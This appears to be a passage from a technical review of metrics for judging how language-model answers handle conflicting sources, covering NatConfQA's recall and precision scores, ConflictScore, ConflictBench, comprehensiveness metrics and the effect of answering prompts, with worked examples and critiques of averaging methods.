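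This weakness arises because the procedure checks only the claims a response makes. Suppose the reference is dogs, cats and ferrets. A response that names only dogs yields one claim, and a response that names all three animals yields three. The reference supports every claim in both responses, so the checks don't reveal that the first response omits cats and ferrets. To find the omission, the judge has to check whether each answer in the reference appears in the response. The procedure doesn't tell it to do this, but the reference is in its prompt, so it may detect the omission anyway, as Opus 4.6 did for 55.5% of the incomplete ASQA responses.

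FActScore has the same weakness, so a model can get a high score by making only a few safe claims. According to Liu and colleagues, SAFE, a later system for checking long texts, compensates by setting a target number of facts for a response. But someone has to choose that number, and a response can reach it without including the right facts.

On QAMPARI, the holistic judge was at least 99% accurate with every model, probably because missing items are easier to spot when both the reference and the response are plain lists. Reference-side decomposition was about as accurate but used 63% to 69% more tokens, so it was not worth using there. On ASQA, it used 28% to 29% more tokens than the holistic design and was 12.5 to 21 points more accurate. The bidirectional design used even more tokens and was less accurate on ASQA than reference-side decomposition alone.

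On TruthfulQA, by contrast, candidate-side decomposition was more accurate than the holistic design with every judge, by 0.5 to 3.3 points, though the difference was statistically significant only for Gemini and Sonnet 4.6. For example, the reference answer to "What side of the road do you have to drive on?" is that it depends on the country, and the false response is that you have to drive on the right. The holistic judge labeled this response partially supported, while the candidate-side judge correctly labeled it unsupported. Zhang hypothesizes that checking claims one by one helps a judge find contradictions.

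Prompt wording seems unlikely to explain the gap on ASQA. The original holistic prompt mentions completeness and the candidate-side prompt does not, so Zhang wrote two more versions of each, including a candidate-side version that asks for "factual accuracy and completeness", and ran them on 50 ASQA rows. With Opus 4.6, all three candidate-side versions scored 78%, while the holistic versions scored 88%, 94% and 94%. Sonnet 4.6, which ran only the new versions, scored 72% and 76% with the candidate-side prompts and 88% with both holistic ones. On TruthfulQA, all six versions scored between 95% and 97.5% with Opus 4.6. Changing the output format or the limit on output length did not close the ASQA gap either. With only 50 ASQA rows, however, a gap of 10 points amounts to five rows.

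### What counts as a complete answer

The labels raise a more serious doubt. Zhang made the incomplete ASQA responses by cutting the list of answers in half and labelled them all partially supported, without a person judging them. A reference-side judge performs almost exactly the check that this label encodes, so its high accuracy shows that it enforces completeness strictly, but not that it is better at recognizing a good answer. The fully supported responses were also unrealistically easy, because they were word-for-word copies of the reference.

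Zhang tested the labels by grading 60 rows by hand, 20 from each dataset, and disagreed with nine of the labels. All nine were among the ten ASQA responses in the sample that the construction method had labelled partially supported. Zhang considered those nine fully supported.

The new labels reversed the ranking of the designs with all three judges. With GPT-4.1, reference-side decomposition fell from 56 correct verdicts to 51, while the holistic design rose from 50 to 53 and candidate-side decomposition from 49 to 54. This is too little evidence to show that candidate-side decomposition is better, because it differs from the holistic design by one or two rows and the labels come from one person, who ran the experiment and may have known the judges' verdicts. But the results do show that the large gaps on ASQA depend on a strict definition of completeness, which that person did not apply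 when grading by hand.

Neither set of labels is quite right for multi-answer questions. One of the nine questions asks when the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution. The response gives 6 December 1865, and the reference also mentions the amendment's passage that January. The date of passage does not answer the question, so the response should count as complete. Another question asks for a Japanese hotel that the same family has run for 1,300 years. The response names Hōshi Ryokan, and the reference also includes Nishiyama Onsen Keiunkan. If both hotels fit, the response has omitted an answer, and the strict label is better.

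In a further test with more natural responses, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each answered 50 ASQA questions. Zhang labelled their full answers as supported and shortened versions as partially supported. Reference-side decomposition accepted only 19% to 36% of the full answers, depending on the judge. Some of these rejections may have been correct, since nobody had checked that the answers covered the whole reference. The shortening also left 25 of the 100 answers unchanged except for an extra full stop. With all three models, the holistic judge agreed with the labels more often than the candidate-side judge did, but the labels are too noisy to show which design is best.

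Information retrieval researchers have long handled the same problem by listing the facts that a good report should contain, called *nuggets*, and checking the report for each one. *Nugget recall* is the share of these facts that the report includes. Reference-side decomposition is essentially the same check, except that the judge derives the list from a reference text instead of receiving it from an assessor. This difference matters because an assessor can leave out the passage of the 13th Amendment and include the second hotel. In the 2003 question-answering evaluation at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US standards institute NIST, assessors also marked some nuggets as vital and computed recall from those alone.

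NatConfQA's answer recall is a form of nugget recall. The annotators wrote each reference answer as a separate item, so the judge does not need to split the reference. Omissions lower recall and unsupported answers lower precision, so the judge does not have to weigh both in a single verdict. But the annotators did not mark any answers as optional, so a response loses as much recall for leaving out a minor answer as for leaving out the main one.

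## From yes-or-no judgments to scores

After splitting a response into answers, the judge must decide which of them the evidence supports and whether the response reports the right conflicts. Nachshoni and colleagues break this task into yes-or-no questions, put them to o4-mini, and compute the scores from the share of "yes" replies.

### The four NatConfQA scores

As before, *y* is the response, *P* the passages, *A* the *m* reference answers and *C* the conflicting pairs among them. The judge extracts *k* answers from the response, *â*₁ to *â*ₖ, and *Ĉ* is the set of pairs among these that the response presents as conflicting. *J*(*a*, *T*) is 1 if the judge finds answer *a* in text *T*, and 0 if not. *K*(*a*, *b*, *T*) is 1 if the judge finds that *T* presents *a* and *b* as conflicting, and 0 if not.

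| Score | Formula | Question for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | Sum of *J*(*a*ᵢ, *y*) over *A*, divided by *m* | Does this reference answer appear in the response? |
| Answer precision | Sum of *J*(*â*ᵢ, *P*) over the extracted answers, divided by *k* | Does this answer from the response appear in the passages? |
| Conflict recall | Sum of *K*(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ, *y*) over *C*, divided by the number of pairs in *C* | Does the response clearly present these two reference answers as conflicting? |
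| Conflict precision | Sum of *K*(*â*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ, *P*) over *Ĉ*, divided by the number of pairs in *Ĉ* | Do the passages clearly present these two answers as conflicting? |

To compute recall, the judge looks for items from the reference in the response. To compute precision, it looks for items from the response in the passages. Answers and conflicts have separate F1 scores.

Nachshoni and colleagues compute every score for each question and then average over the questions, so a question with ten answers counts as much as one with two. The conflicting questions have only 1.3 conflicting pairs on average, so conflict recall is either 0 or 1 on most of them. GPT-4o's average conflict recall of 37.8% with the default prompt means that it signalled the conflict in roughly 38 of every 100 such questions.

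### Lenient and strict wording

The prompt for answer recall is very lenient. A reference answer counts as present "even if it's noted as incorrect, anecdotal or implicitly mentioned". Suppose a response reads, "X lowers blood pressure, and the trial that found no effect was wrong." Both findings are present, so answer recall is perfect. The response also makes the conflict clear, so conflict recall is probably perfect too. But the response takes a side that the passages may not justify. The conflict-aware answering prompt includes an instruction to stay "objective and neutral", but none of the four scores measures neutrality.

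This leniency is somewhat reasonable, because the conflict scores measure the relation between the answers. For the warming question, the response "Between 0.45 and 0.8" can get full answer recall, but it should get a conflict recall of 0.

The prompt for answer precision also accepts anecdotal and implicit mentions, but it leaves out the word "incorrect", so the judge has no clear instruction for a passage that mentions a claim only to debunk it. A response that repeated the debunked claim as fact might therefore get credit for it.

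The prompt for conflict precision has a bigger problem, because it asks whether two answers are "clearly indicated as conflicting" in the passages, and separate sources rarely mention each other. One abstract may report that a drug works and another that it does not, without mentioning the disagreement. If o4-mini took the wording literally, almost no conflict would pass. All eight models tested had an average conflict precision above 80%, so o4-mini probably infers conflicts from what the passages report. The prompt also states that both answers are in the passages, which is false if the response invented one of them.

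### A worked example

Suppose the question is "What are the effects of drug X?" and there are four reference answers: X lowers blood pressure, does not lower it, causes headaches, and aids sleep. The first two conflict. Of the five passages, two report that X lowers blood pressure, one that it does not, one that it causes headaches, and one that it improves sleep. Consider two responses:

- **Response 1:** "Two sources report that X lowers blood pressure, but another reports that it does not. X also causes headaches and cures colds."
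- **Response 2:** "X lowers blood pressure and causes headaches."

A good split of Response 1 gives four answers: lowers blood pressure, does not lower it, causes headaches, and cures colds. Three of the four reference answers appear in the response, so answer recall is 3/4. Three of the response's four answers appear in the passages, so answer precision is also 3/4. The response reports one conflict, the one in the reference, and the passages support it.

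Response 2 has two answers. The passages support both, but they cover only half of the reference, and the response reports no conflict.

| Score | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Answer precision | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| Answer F1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Conflict recall | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0/1 = 0.00 |
| Conflict precision | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0/0, undefined |
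| Conflict F1 | 1.00 | undefined |

The two responses look similar on answer scores alone. Response 2 even has perfect precision, although a reader would think that nobody disputes the effect on blood pressure. Conflict recall reveals that Response 2 omits this dispute. The invented cold cure lowers Response 1's answer precision by only a quarter, the same as a trivial mistake would, because every answer has equal weight.

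Computing these few numbers takes many judgments because the researchers' prompts handle one answer or one pair at a time. If the judge looks for conflicts by checking every pair of extracted answers, Response 1 needs 17 calls: one to split it, eight for the answer scores, six to look for conflicts among its four answers, and two for the conflict scores. An error in any of these calls can change the result.

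### When a score is undefined

Response 2 reports no conflicts, so its conflict precision is 0 divided by 0. A researcher could set the precision to 0, set it to 1 because the response made no false report, or leave the question out of the average.

The first two give the same F1, because conflict recall is 0 and the harmonic mean of 0 and any positive number is 0. If precision is also 0, the usual convention sets F1 to 0 as well. Leaving the question out, however, can change the average F1 a lot. Suppose a model is given ten questions with one conflict each, reports one conflict correctly and reports none for the other nine questions. Its conflict recall is 0.1. Its average F1 is also 0.1 if the nine responses that report no conflict count as 0, but 1 if they are left out.

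Nachshoni and colleagues do not say which rule they used, but their averages give a clue. With the default prompt, GPT-4o had a conflict precision of 85.4, a conflict recall of 37.8 and a conflict F1 of 67.2. These three numbers cannot all be averages over the same questions.

Averaging precision and recall across responses before computing F1 never gives a lower result than averaging the responses' F1 scores, because the harmonic mean is concave. Suppose one response has precision 1 and recall 0, and another has 1 for both. Their F1 scores are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. Their average precision is 1 and their average recall is 0.5, which give an F1 of 0.67.

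Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved this for classifiers, with one precision *P* and one recall *R* for each of *n* classes. The F1 of the averages minus the average F1 equals

1 ÷ (*n* Σₓ(*P*ₓ + *R*ₓ)) × Σₓ,ᵧ (*P*ₓ*R*ᵧ − *P*ᵧ*R*ₓ)² ÷ ((*P*ₓ + *R*ₓ)(*P*ᵧ + *R*ᵧ)),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of classes *x* and *y*, leaving out any whose precision and recall are both 0. Every term is a square divided by a positive number, so the difference cannot be negative. The algebra works equally well with questions in place of classes. The average F1 for GPT-4o therefore cannot exceed 2 × 85.4 × 37.8 ÷ (85.4 + 37.8) = 52.4, which is almost 15 points below the reported figure.

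The most likely explanation is that the researchers averaged F1 over fewer questions than recall, leaving out responses that reported no conflict. They don't state this. It is an inference from the published averages, but the other results fit it. Conflict F1 exceeds the same kind of limit for all eight models, while answer F1 never does. This difference is expected, because nearly every response contains at least one answer and so has a defined answer precision.

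The scores from a human grader support the same conclusion. With the conflict-aware prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a conflict F1 of 100 but a conflict recall of 80. An average F1 of 100 requires perfect recall on every question included, so the average must leave out the questions with missed conflicts. The model's conflict precision was 93.3, so the average must also leave out at least one response with a false conflict. The F1 formula also divides 0 by 0 when a response's precision and recall are both 0, which could explain why that response was left out.

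GPT-4o's scores allow an estimate of how much is missing. Even with perfect precision, an average F1 of 67.2 requires an average recall of at least 50.6. If recall was 0 on all the omitted questions, the F1 average covers at most 37.8 ÷ 50.6, or about 75%, of the questions.

Leaving out silent responses helps the model that is silent most often, so conflict recall is the safer number to compare. GPT-4o had the lowest conflict recall of the eight models but a higher conflict F1 than DeepSeek-R1 (66.9) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (66.4), which had recalls of 50.6 and 54.7. The three models' precision differs by less than three points.

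The choice of formula can matter even when no questions are missing. Opitz and Burst give an example in which biasing a classifier towards one class raises the F1 of the averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers the average F1 from 0.49 to 0.48. They recommend the average F1, which Nachshoni and colleagues say they use, and ask researchers to at least state which formula they chose.

When a question has no conflict, *C* is empty, so conflict recall is undefined for every response, and conflict precision is undefined for a response that correctly reports no conflict. Nachshoni and colleagues report only the answer scores for the 408 non-conflicting instances. A model could therefore falsely signal conflicts on these questions without lowering its published conflict scores. A simple remedy would be to report how often a model signals a conflict when the reference contains none.

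### ConflictScore

ConflictScore, the measure from Liu and colleagues, needs no reference answers. For each claim in a response, a language model labels every document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. If *D*⁺ is the number of documents that support a claim and *D*⁻ the number that contradict it, the two versions of the score are:

- **CS-C**, the share of claims for which *D*⁺ and *D*⁻ are both above 0.
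- **CS-R**, the average over all claims of *D*⁻ ÷ (*D*⁺ + *D*⁻).

Lower is better for both scores. Liu and colleagues illustrate them with a response that denies that IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, is fundamentally more secure than IPv4. One document supports this claim and five contradict it, so CS-C is 1 and CS-R is 5/6, or 0.83. If the response had agreed with the majority of documents, CS-C would still have been 1, but CS-R would have fallen to 0.17. CS-C measures how many of the claims are contested, while CS-R measures how much of the evidence is against them.

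CS-C alone does not penalize a claim that every relevant document contradicts, because *D*⁺ is then 0 and the claim does not count as conflicted. A response that said only "X raises blood pressure" could therefore get a perfect CS-C of 0 and the worst possible CS-R of 1.

Response 2 from the example contains two claims. Two documents support "X lowers blood pressure" and one contradicts it, which gives a ratio of 1/3. One document supports the headache claim and none contradicts it, which gives 0. CS-C is therefore 1/2, and CS-R is (1/3 + 0) ÷ 2, or 0.17.

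The result for Response 1 depends on whether the judge splits its first sentence into separate claims. Liu and colleagues tell the judge that a document supports a claim if it supports any part of it, because they want to reward responses that hedge. If the judge leaves the sentence whole, all three documents on blood pressure support part of it and none counts as contradicting it. If the judge splits it into "X lowers blood pressure" and "X does not lower blood pressure", the documents divide two to one on the first claim and one to two on the second. Both claims are conflicted, with ratios of 1/3 and 2/3.

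No document mentions colds, so the ratio for the cold cure is 0 ÷ 0. The researchers give no rule for this case, and the table lists it as 0.

| Response | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|
| Response 1, first sentence whole | 0/3 = 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Response 1, first sentence split | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Response 2 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.17 |

When the judge splits the hedged sentence at "but", Response 1 falls from a perfect score to one that is no better than Response 2's on CS-C and worse on CS-R. Leaving the cold cure out of the average instead raises the split version's CS-R to 0.33. A response that reports the dispute can therefore score worse than one that omits it, solely because of the split.

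Liu and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and suspect it explains why telling Qwen3-32B to attribute each statement to its source gave a worse CS-C (0.558) than a brief instruction to hedge (0.520). Splitting "A found this; B found that" produces two claims that each take one side, even though the whole may read as balanced. They prompt the splitting model only for individual claims, with no instruction to keep contrasts together. They suggest merging related statements into one qualified claim before scoring, which seems necessary for multi-answer questions.

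The example shows two other gaps. The cold cure does not worsen Response 1's scores, because a claim that no document addresses does not count as a conflict. A response that said only "X causes headaches" would score a perfect 0 on both measures, since it makes no contested claim. ConflictScore checks only the claims a response includes, so it can detect overconfidence in them but not omissions.

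### Testing ConflictScore

Liu and colleagues assembled ConflictBench from existing datasets to test whether a language model can label the documents reliably. It has 2,293 claims with documents, and the evidence conflicts for 1,280 of the claims. For each claim, the judge decides whether at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a precision of 0.980, a recall of 0.901 and an F1 of 0.939. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar F1 scores of 0.933 and 0.937.

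These are strong results, but many of the examples without a conflict are easy. In every source dataset except ConflictingQA, these examples generally combine a supporting document with two random documents retrieved for other questions, so the judge only has to identify the random ones as irrelevant. Gemini correctly classified every such example from two of the datasets. ConflictingQA has real web pages about a single disputed topic, and Gemini correctly classified only 83.5% of its 79 examples without a conflict, while Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly classified 70.9%. False alarms are therefore probably more common in ordinary use than the overall precision suggests.

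The researchers also inspected 50 of Gemini's errors, about a third of the total. They attributed 28 to wrong or outdated labels in the source datasets, 11 to documents that contradict themselves, six to faulty inference by the judge, and five to confusion between people or things with similar names. If the same proportions hold for all the errors, Gemini's true accuracy is about 97% rather than 93.5%. That estimate is probably too high, because nobody checked the cases where the judge agreed with a wrong label.

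The label and the judge can both be wrong. One of the 28 cases is the claim that surfing is going to be added to the Olympics. The printed evidence lists sports that applied in 2008, including karate, squash and golf, but does not mention surfing. The dataset labels the evidence as supporting the claim, and Gemini labelled it as contradicting it, but "irrelevant" looks like the best answer.

Another case shows that the datasets do not share one definition of a conflict. The claim is about a Thomas Douglas who acquired a land grant called Assiniboia, and the document is about Thomas Monteath Douglas, an officer in the Bengal Army. The dataset's label is "contradicts", and Gemini's answer is "irrelevant". Both texts can be true because they describe different people, so Gemini's answer fits the definition of a conflicting pair better than the label does.

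Documents that contradict themselves are a problem for the method as well as the judge. In one printed example, some experts think cats can read human emotions and others disagree. ConflictScore allows one label per document, so a review article that presents both sides has to count for only one. NatConfQA avoids this problem because its judge checks the passages as a whole for conflicts.

ConflictBench supplies the claims ready-made, so it doesn't test the splitting or the final scores. When Liu and colleagues removed the rule about partial support on 100 examples, recall stayed at 0.896 and precision rose from 0.984 to 1.000. But most of the claims are simple statements, and the rule exists for hedged ones, so this experiment provides little evidence about cases such as Response 1.

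### Answers that are only jointly impossible

NatConfQA records conflicts between two answers at a time. Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, give an example that this approach misses:

- The train comes at 8 or at 9 in the morning.
- It doesn't come at 8.
- It doesn't come at 9.

Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot. If they were the reference answers to a question, *C* would be empty and NatConfQA would classify the question as non-conflicting. A response that correctly warned that the three could not all be true would get no credit. If the judge recorded the warning as three conflicting pairs, the response's conflict precision could be 0/3.

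This probably affects few questions in NatConfQA. The yes-or-no questions have only two answers, and the conflicting wh-questions average 2.6. The problem grows with longer lists, since ten answers form 45 pairs but 120 groups of three.

Song and colleagues compared two ways of using GPT-4o to decide whether a set of statements is consistent. The model either checked every pair, calling the set inconsistent if any pair failed, or read the whole set at once. Reading the whole set gave a higher macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for consistent and inconsistent sets. The score rose from 0.493 to 0.710 on Set-SNLI, which has sentences built from logical rules, and from 0.566 to 0.926 on Set-LConVQA, which has questions and answers about objects such as a brown desk.

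The train problem does not explain the larger gain, because every inconsistent set in Set-LConVQA contains two statements that contradict each other directly, and a perfect pairwise check would find them all. An imperfect check has trouble because its false alarms accumulate. The researchers merged up to four sets, and four sets contain about 14 statements, or 91 pairs. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of consistent pairs, independently of one another, it would reject about 60% of consistent sets of that size. NatConfQA is less vulnerable because it scores each pair separately, so a false alarm lowers conflict precision but doesn't change the other pairs' scores.

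A small model that Song and colleagues trained for the task outperformed GPT-4o, scoring 0.969 on Set-LConVQA and 0.941 on Set-SNLI. But when they trained it on only one of the datasets, its score on the other fell to about 0.5 or below. It would need suitable training examples before it could replace a general judge.

A logic solver can check exactly whether a whole set of answers is consistent, if someone can translate the answers into formulas. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, do this for answers to several related questions about one case, such as a scheduling problem. They report the share of cases whose answers can all be true together, how often a new answer makes a consistent set inconsistent, and how many answers must change to restore consistency. When they used the solver to find contradictions and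 had the model repair them, the share of consistent cases rose from 0.56 to 0.94.

These measures would have to be used differently for multi-answer questions. Salla and colleagues want the model to remove contradictions, but a good response about drug X has to keep both findings on blood pressure and report that they disagree. A high consistency score would therefore not show that the response is good, though a solver could help identify which reference answers cannot all be true. Translating "lowers blood pressure" into logic would also require decisions about doses, patients and periods that the passages may not specify.

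### Viewpoints that a response leaves out

ConflictScore ignores omissions, and NatConfQA's answer recall can detect them only if the annotators listed the missing answer. In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) instead check the response against statements taken from the source texts. Their score is the share of relevant source statements that the response covers.

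For drug X, the sources contain four distinct findings. Response 1 covers three, so its comprehensiveness score is 0.75, and Response 2 covers two, so its score is 0.50. These scores equal answer recall because the reference list in this example is complete. If the headache passage also mentioned nausea and the annotators had overlooked it, answer recall would stay the same, but the comprehensiveness scores would fall to 3/5 and 2/5.

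Dejl and colleagues tested three ways to find the covered and missing statements:

- The first splits the response and the sources into short statements and checks which statements imply which others.
- The second generates questions from all the texts, answers them from each text separately, and compares the answers.
- The third, which they call end-to-end, gives a language model the question, the sources and the response in one prompt and asks for both lists.

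The first method did worst, probably because it compares statements without their context. It also needs many comparisons. The researchers' formula gives 540 for four statements from the response and 20 from the sources.

The researchers compared the methods on responses for which they knew roughly what was missing. In WikiContradict, for example, people had recorded whether each response used neither, one or both of the contradictory passages. The researchers then counted how often the scores matched this information. The best end-to-end version, with Meta's Llama 4 as the judge, had an average match rate of 0.85 over two datasets, and the best question-based version had 0.81. The end-to-end method depended more on the choice of judge. Its average performance had a standard deviation of 0.044 across five judges, compared with 0.009 for the question-based method.

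A match rate measures how often scores fall on the expected side of a threshold, not whether a value such as 0.7 is accurate. Dejl and colleagues used both methods to score the same responses to 500 questions from Reddit. The most comprehensive model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, got 0.71 from the question-based method and 0.83 from the end-to-end one, though both methods ranked the same models first and last. The researchers think the question-based method gives lower scores because it breaks the sources into more facts. A comprehensiveness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

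The score also does not measure how a response relates the viewpoints it covers. The first two methods label contradictory statements, but the score does not use these labels. A response that listed both findings on blood pressure in separate paragraphs, without noting the disagreement, could still get full marks.

Comprehensiveness also rewards repeating any relevant source, even an inaccurate one. Dejl and colleagues warn that a model may lose marks for leaving out misinformation. Suppose a sixth passage wrongly reported that X cures colds. Response 1 would rise from 3/4 to 4/5 for repeating the error, and Response 2 would fall from 2/4 to 2/5 for omitting it. NatConfQA has a similar weakness, since the same passage would raise Response 1's answer precision from 3/4 to 4/4.

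## What the tests show about models, and the effect of the answering prompt

The published NatConfQA scores date from May 2025, when Nachshoni and colleagues tested eight models that were strong at the time. Four were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they respond: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The other four (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) respond directly. All four developers have since released newer models, which these scores don't cover.

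Each model answered the 269 conflicting questions with two prompts. The default prompt is an instruction to write one concise sentence that includes "every distinct answer" in the passages. The conflict-aware prompt adds a sentence with instructions to "clearly indicate which ones are in conflict" and to stay neutral. The table shows each model's conflict recall and answer recall as percentages.

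| Model (May 2025) | Conflict recall, default | Conflict recall, conflict-aware | Answer recall, default | Answer recall, conflict-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8 | 84.4 | 71.1 | 78.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.8 | 79.7 | 67.7 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.5 | 70.9 | 65.2 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.7 | 62.2 | 63.8 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.6 | 64.4 | 57.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.3 | 59.3 | 56.0 | 52.7 |
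| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 70.7 | 60.6 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 37.8 | 65.4 | 59.3 | 66.0 |

With the default prompt, even o3 missed about a third of the conflicts, and GPT-4o missed more than 60%. When a model reported a conflict, it was usually present in the passages (conflict precision was between 80.2% and 85.8%).

The extra sentence in the conflict-aware prompt raised conflict recall for all eight models, by 7.5 to 27.6 points, and every gain was statistically significant. Precision changed less, though DeepSeek-R1 lost 6.8 points. The ranking also changed, with GPT-4o moving from last under the default prompt to fifth under the conflict-aware one, so comparing models on a single prompt can mislead.

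Being a reasoning model doesn't clearly explain which models did well. The two best were reasoning models, but DeepSeek-R1 scored below DeepSeek-V3 with both prompts, and Qwen3-235B scored 11 points below the older Qwen2.5-72B when both were given the extra sentence. The researchers capped outputs at 512 tokens, which may have cut short some responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B if the cap included their reasoning text.

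The answer recall figures look too low. With the conflict-aware prompt, six of the eight models have higher conflict recall than answer recall, which is odd because a response can't present two answers as conflicting without including both. Two-thirds of these questions are yes-or-no questions, where any response that signals the conflict has full answer recall. The most likely explanation is that the judge, o4-mini, sometimes failed to find an answer in a response and then, in a separate call, found that the same answer conflicted with another.

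### What the extra sentence changes

The default prompt doesn't include an instruction to point out conflicts, so a model that lists two incompatible figures without comment has still followed it. The conflict-aware prompt therefore changes the task as well as helping models do it. Its wording is also very close to that of the judge prompt, which is used to check whether two answers are "clearly indicated as conflicting". Some of the gain may come from models explicitly stating conflicts they would otherwise have implied.

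Few people ask a search assistant for every distinct answer, as the default prompt does, so the default scores may be higher than they would be in everyday use. The other prompt's one-sentence limit is also unusual, and it leaves little room to explain a disagreement.

The sentence helped least where a question had both conflicting and compatible answers. Average conflict recall on these mixed questions rose from 46.0% to 53.3%. It rose from 54.5% to 71.3% on yes-or-no questions, and from 53.1% to 72.9% on wh-questions whose answers all conflict. The 90% confidence intervals for the two mixed scores extend about six points either way, so the size of that gain is uncertain. Nachshoni and colleagues suggest that the mixture confuses models. The number of answers may matter as much, because a mixed question needs at least three and the model has to fit them all into one sentence.

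On questions without conflicts, the sentence lowered answer F1 for all four of the models tested, by 0.1 points for GPT-4o, 1.0 for DeepSeek-V3, 1.2 for o3 and 5.5 for DeepSeek-R1. A developer who added the sentence to every prompt would probably accept that drop, except perhaps with DeepSeek-R1. False reports of conflict would be more serious, but the published scores for these questions don't measure them.

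With the default prompt, all four models had an answer F1 above 90 on the questions without a conflict, compared with 65 to 77 on the conflicting ones. Part of this gap arises because a yes-or-no question without a conflict has only one reference answer, so a model can't leave out a second. Nachshoni and colleagues take the gap as a sign that conflicts make answers harder to find and combine.

### How the responses fail

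A graduate student read 160 responses to conflicting questions, 40 each from o3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, all written with the default prompt. Half contained an error, and the student assigned each error to one category.

| Error | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one answer | The sources say that Antarctica gains 82 gigatonnes of ice a year and that it loses 220. The response gives only the gain. | 42% |
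| Generalising | The sources put global warming at 0.45 °C and 0.8 °C. The response says "between 0.45 to 0.8". | 17% |
| Inventing a reconciliation | Given the same two figures, the response says that the rise was 0.45 °C until 1945 and 0.8 °C afterwards. | 13% |
| Not answering | Asked how fast Greenland is losing ice, the response says that Greenland is a large landmass covered in ice. | 5% |

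The shares add up to 77% and must be shares of the 80 errors, because 77% of all 160 responses would be about 123 errors. They correspond to roughly 34, 14, 10 and 4 responses. The remaining 18 or so errors fitted none of the categories, which makes "other" the second most common kind.

The invented reconciliation is probably the worst of these for a reader. Someone who sees only the gain in Antarctic ice might check another source and discover the dispute, but the sentence about 1945 explains the discrepancy away with a made-up history.

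Nachshoni and colleagues describe these errors as techniques for overcoming conflicts. This description assumes that the model detected the conflict, but the response alone doesn't show whether it did. A model that gives one figure may have noticed the other and left it out, or may have overlooked it.

### Detecting a conflict and reporting it

Two studies from November 2026 suggest that models often don't mention conflicts they have detected, although neither tests conflicts between passages. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath et al., 2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, multiple-choice questions that the models reliably answered correctly. Each question came with a document arguing for a wrong option. The model had to justify its choice in two to four sentences, and only about a third of the justifications mentioned that the document contradicted the model's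 prior knowledge.

The researchers also examined the models' reasoning. For Gemini and two open-weight models, the conflict appeared considerably more often in the reasoning than in the justification, so their justifications sometimes omitted a conflict that had been identified in the reasoning. For Claude, it appeared more often in the justification. Such omissions therefore explain why some models' justifications don't mention the conflict, but this doesn't hold for all models. Many responses showed no sign of the conflict in either place.

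*Silent Arbitration* (2026) studies instructions that ask a model to adopt two incompatible personas. When the researchers asked directly whether the personas were compatible, 96% of responses raised the problem (33% said the personas were incompatible and another 63% mentioned some tension). In ordinary tasks, 50% raised it (7% and 43%).

If models treat conflicting passages in the same way, the extra sentence in NatConfQA mostly gets them to report what they had already found. This would explain why such a short instruction added 27.6 points to GPT-4o's conflict recall. Cattan and colleagues also found that explicit prompting improved responses to conflicting search results, which is consistent with this explanation. But models still have to detect a conflict before they can report it, and Hou and colleagues found in 2024 that they had particular trouble with implicit contradictions.

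Models can also report a conflict without responding to it sensibly. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models on conflicting records about a user. The models often described the conflict but then failed to express suitable uncertainty or ask the question that would have resolved it.

### A test in which prompting hardly helped

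Liu and colleagues got a less encouraging result in June 2026. They tested GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B on 100 disputed questions from ConflictingQA, each with web pages on both sides. The prompts didn't show the models the questions, but asked for a report of up to three paragraphs on each question's topic. If the question was whether infinite scrolling is a good web design technique, the prompt would ask for a report about infinite scrolling.

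The plain prompt did not mention disagreement. The balanced prompt told the model to hedge and to acknowledge potential conflicts. The "super-balanced" prompt gave detailed rules, such as attributing statements to their sources and avoiding definite claims unless several documents agreed. The table gives CS-C, the share of contested claims, so lower is better.

| Model (June 2026) | Plain | Balanced | Super-balanced |
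|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

The largest improvement was less than two percentage points, and Qwen3-32B did worst with the most detailed instructions. Liu and colleagues give no margins of error for these averages, so some of the differences may be noise. They call the results "suggestive rather than conclusive" but think prompting alone may do little to make models acknowledge conflicts. On NatConfQA, however, a single sentence in the prompt had a large effect.

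The choice of models probably doesn't explain the difference. Mini and Nano are small versions of GPT-5.4, but they are newer than any model in the NatConfQA experiment. Qwen3-32B is a smaller relative of Qwen3-235B, which gained nine points in that experiment. The wording of the prompts doesn't explain it well either. The balanced prompt is vaguer than NatConfQA's sentence, but the super-balanced prompt includes an explicit instruction to acknowledge conflicting viewpoints.

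The task may matter more. A NatConfQA question identifies the point in dispute, but a model asked for a report on infinite scrolling has to decide which disagreements to include among everything else the pages cover.

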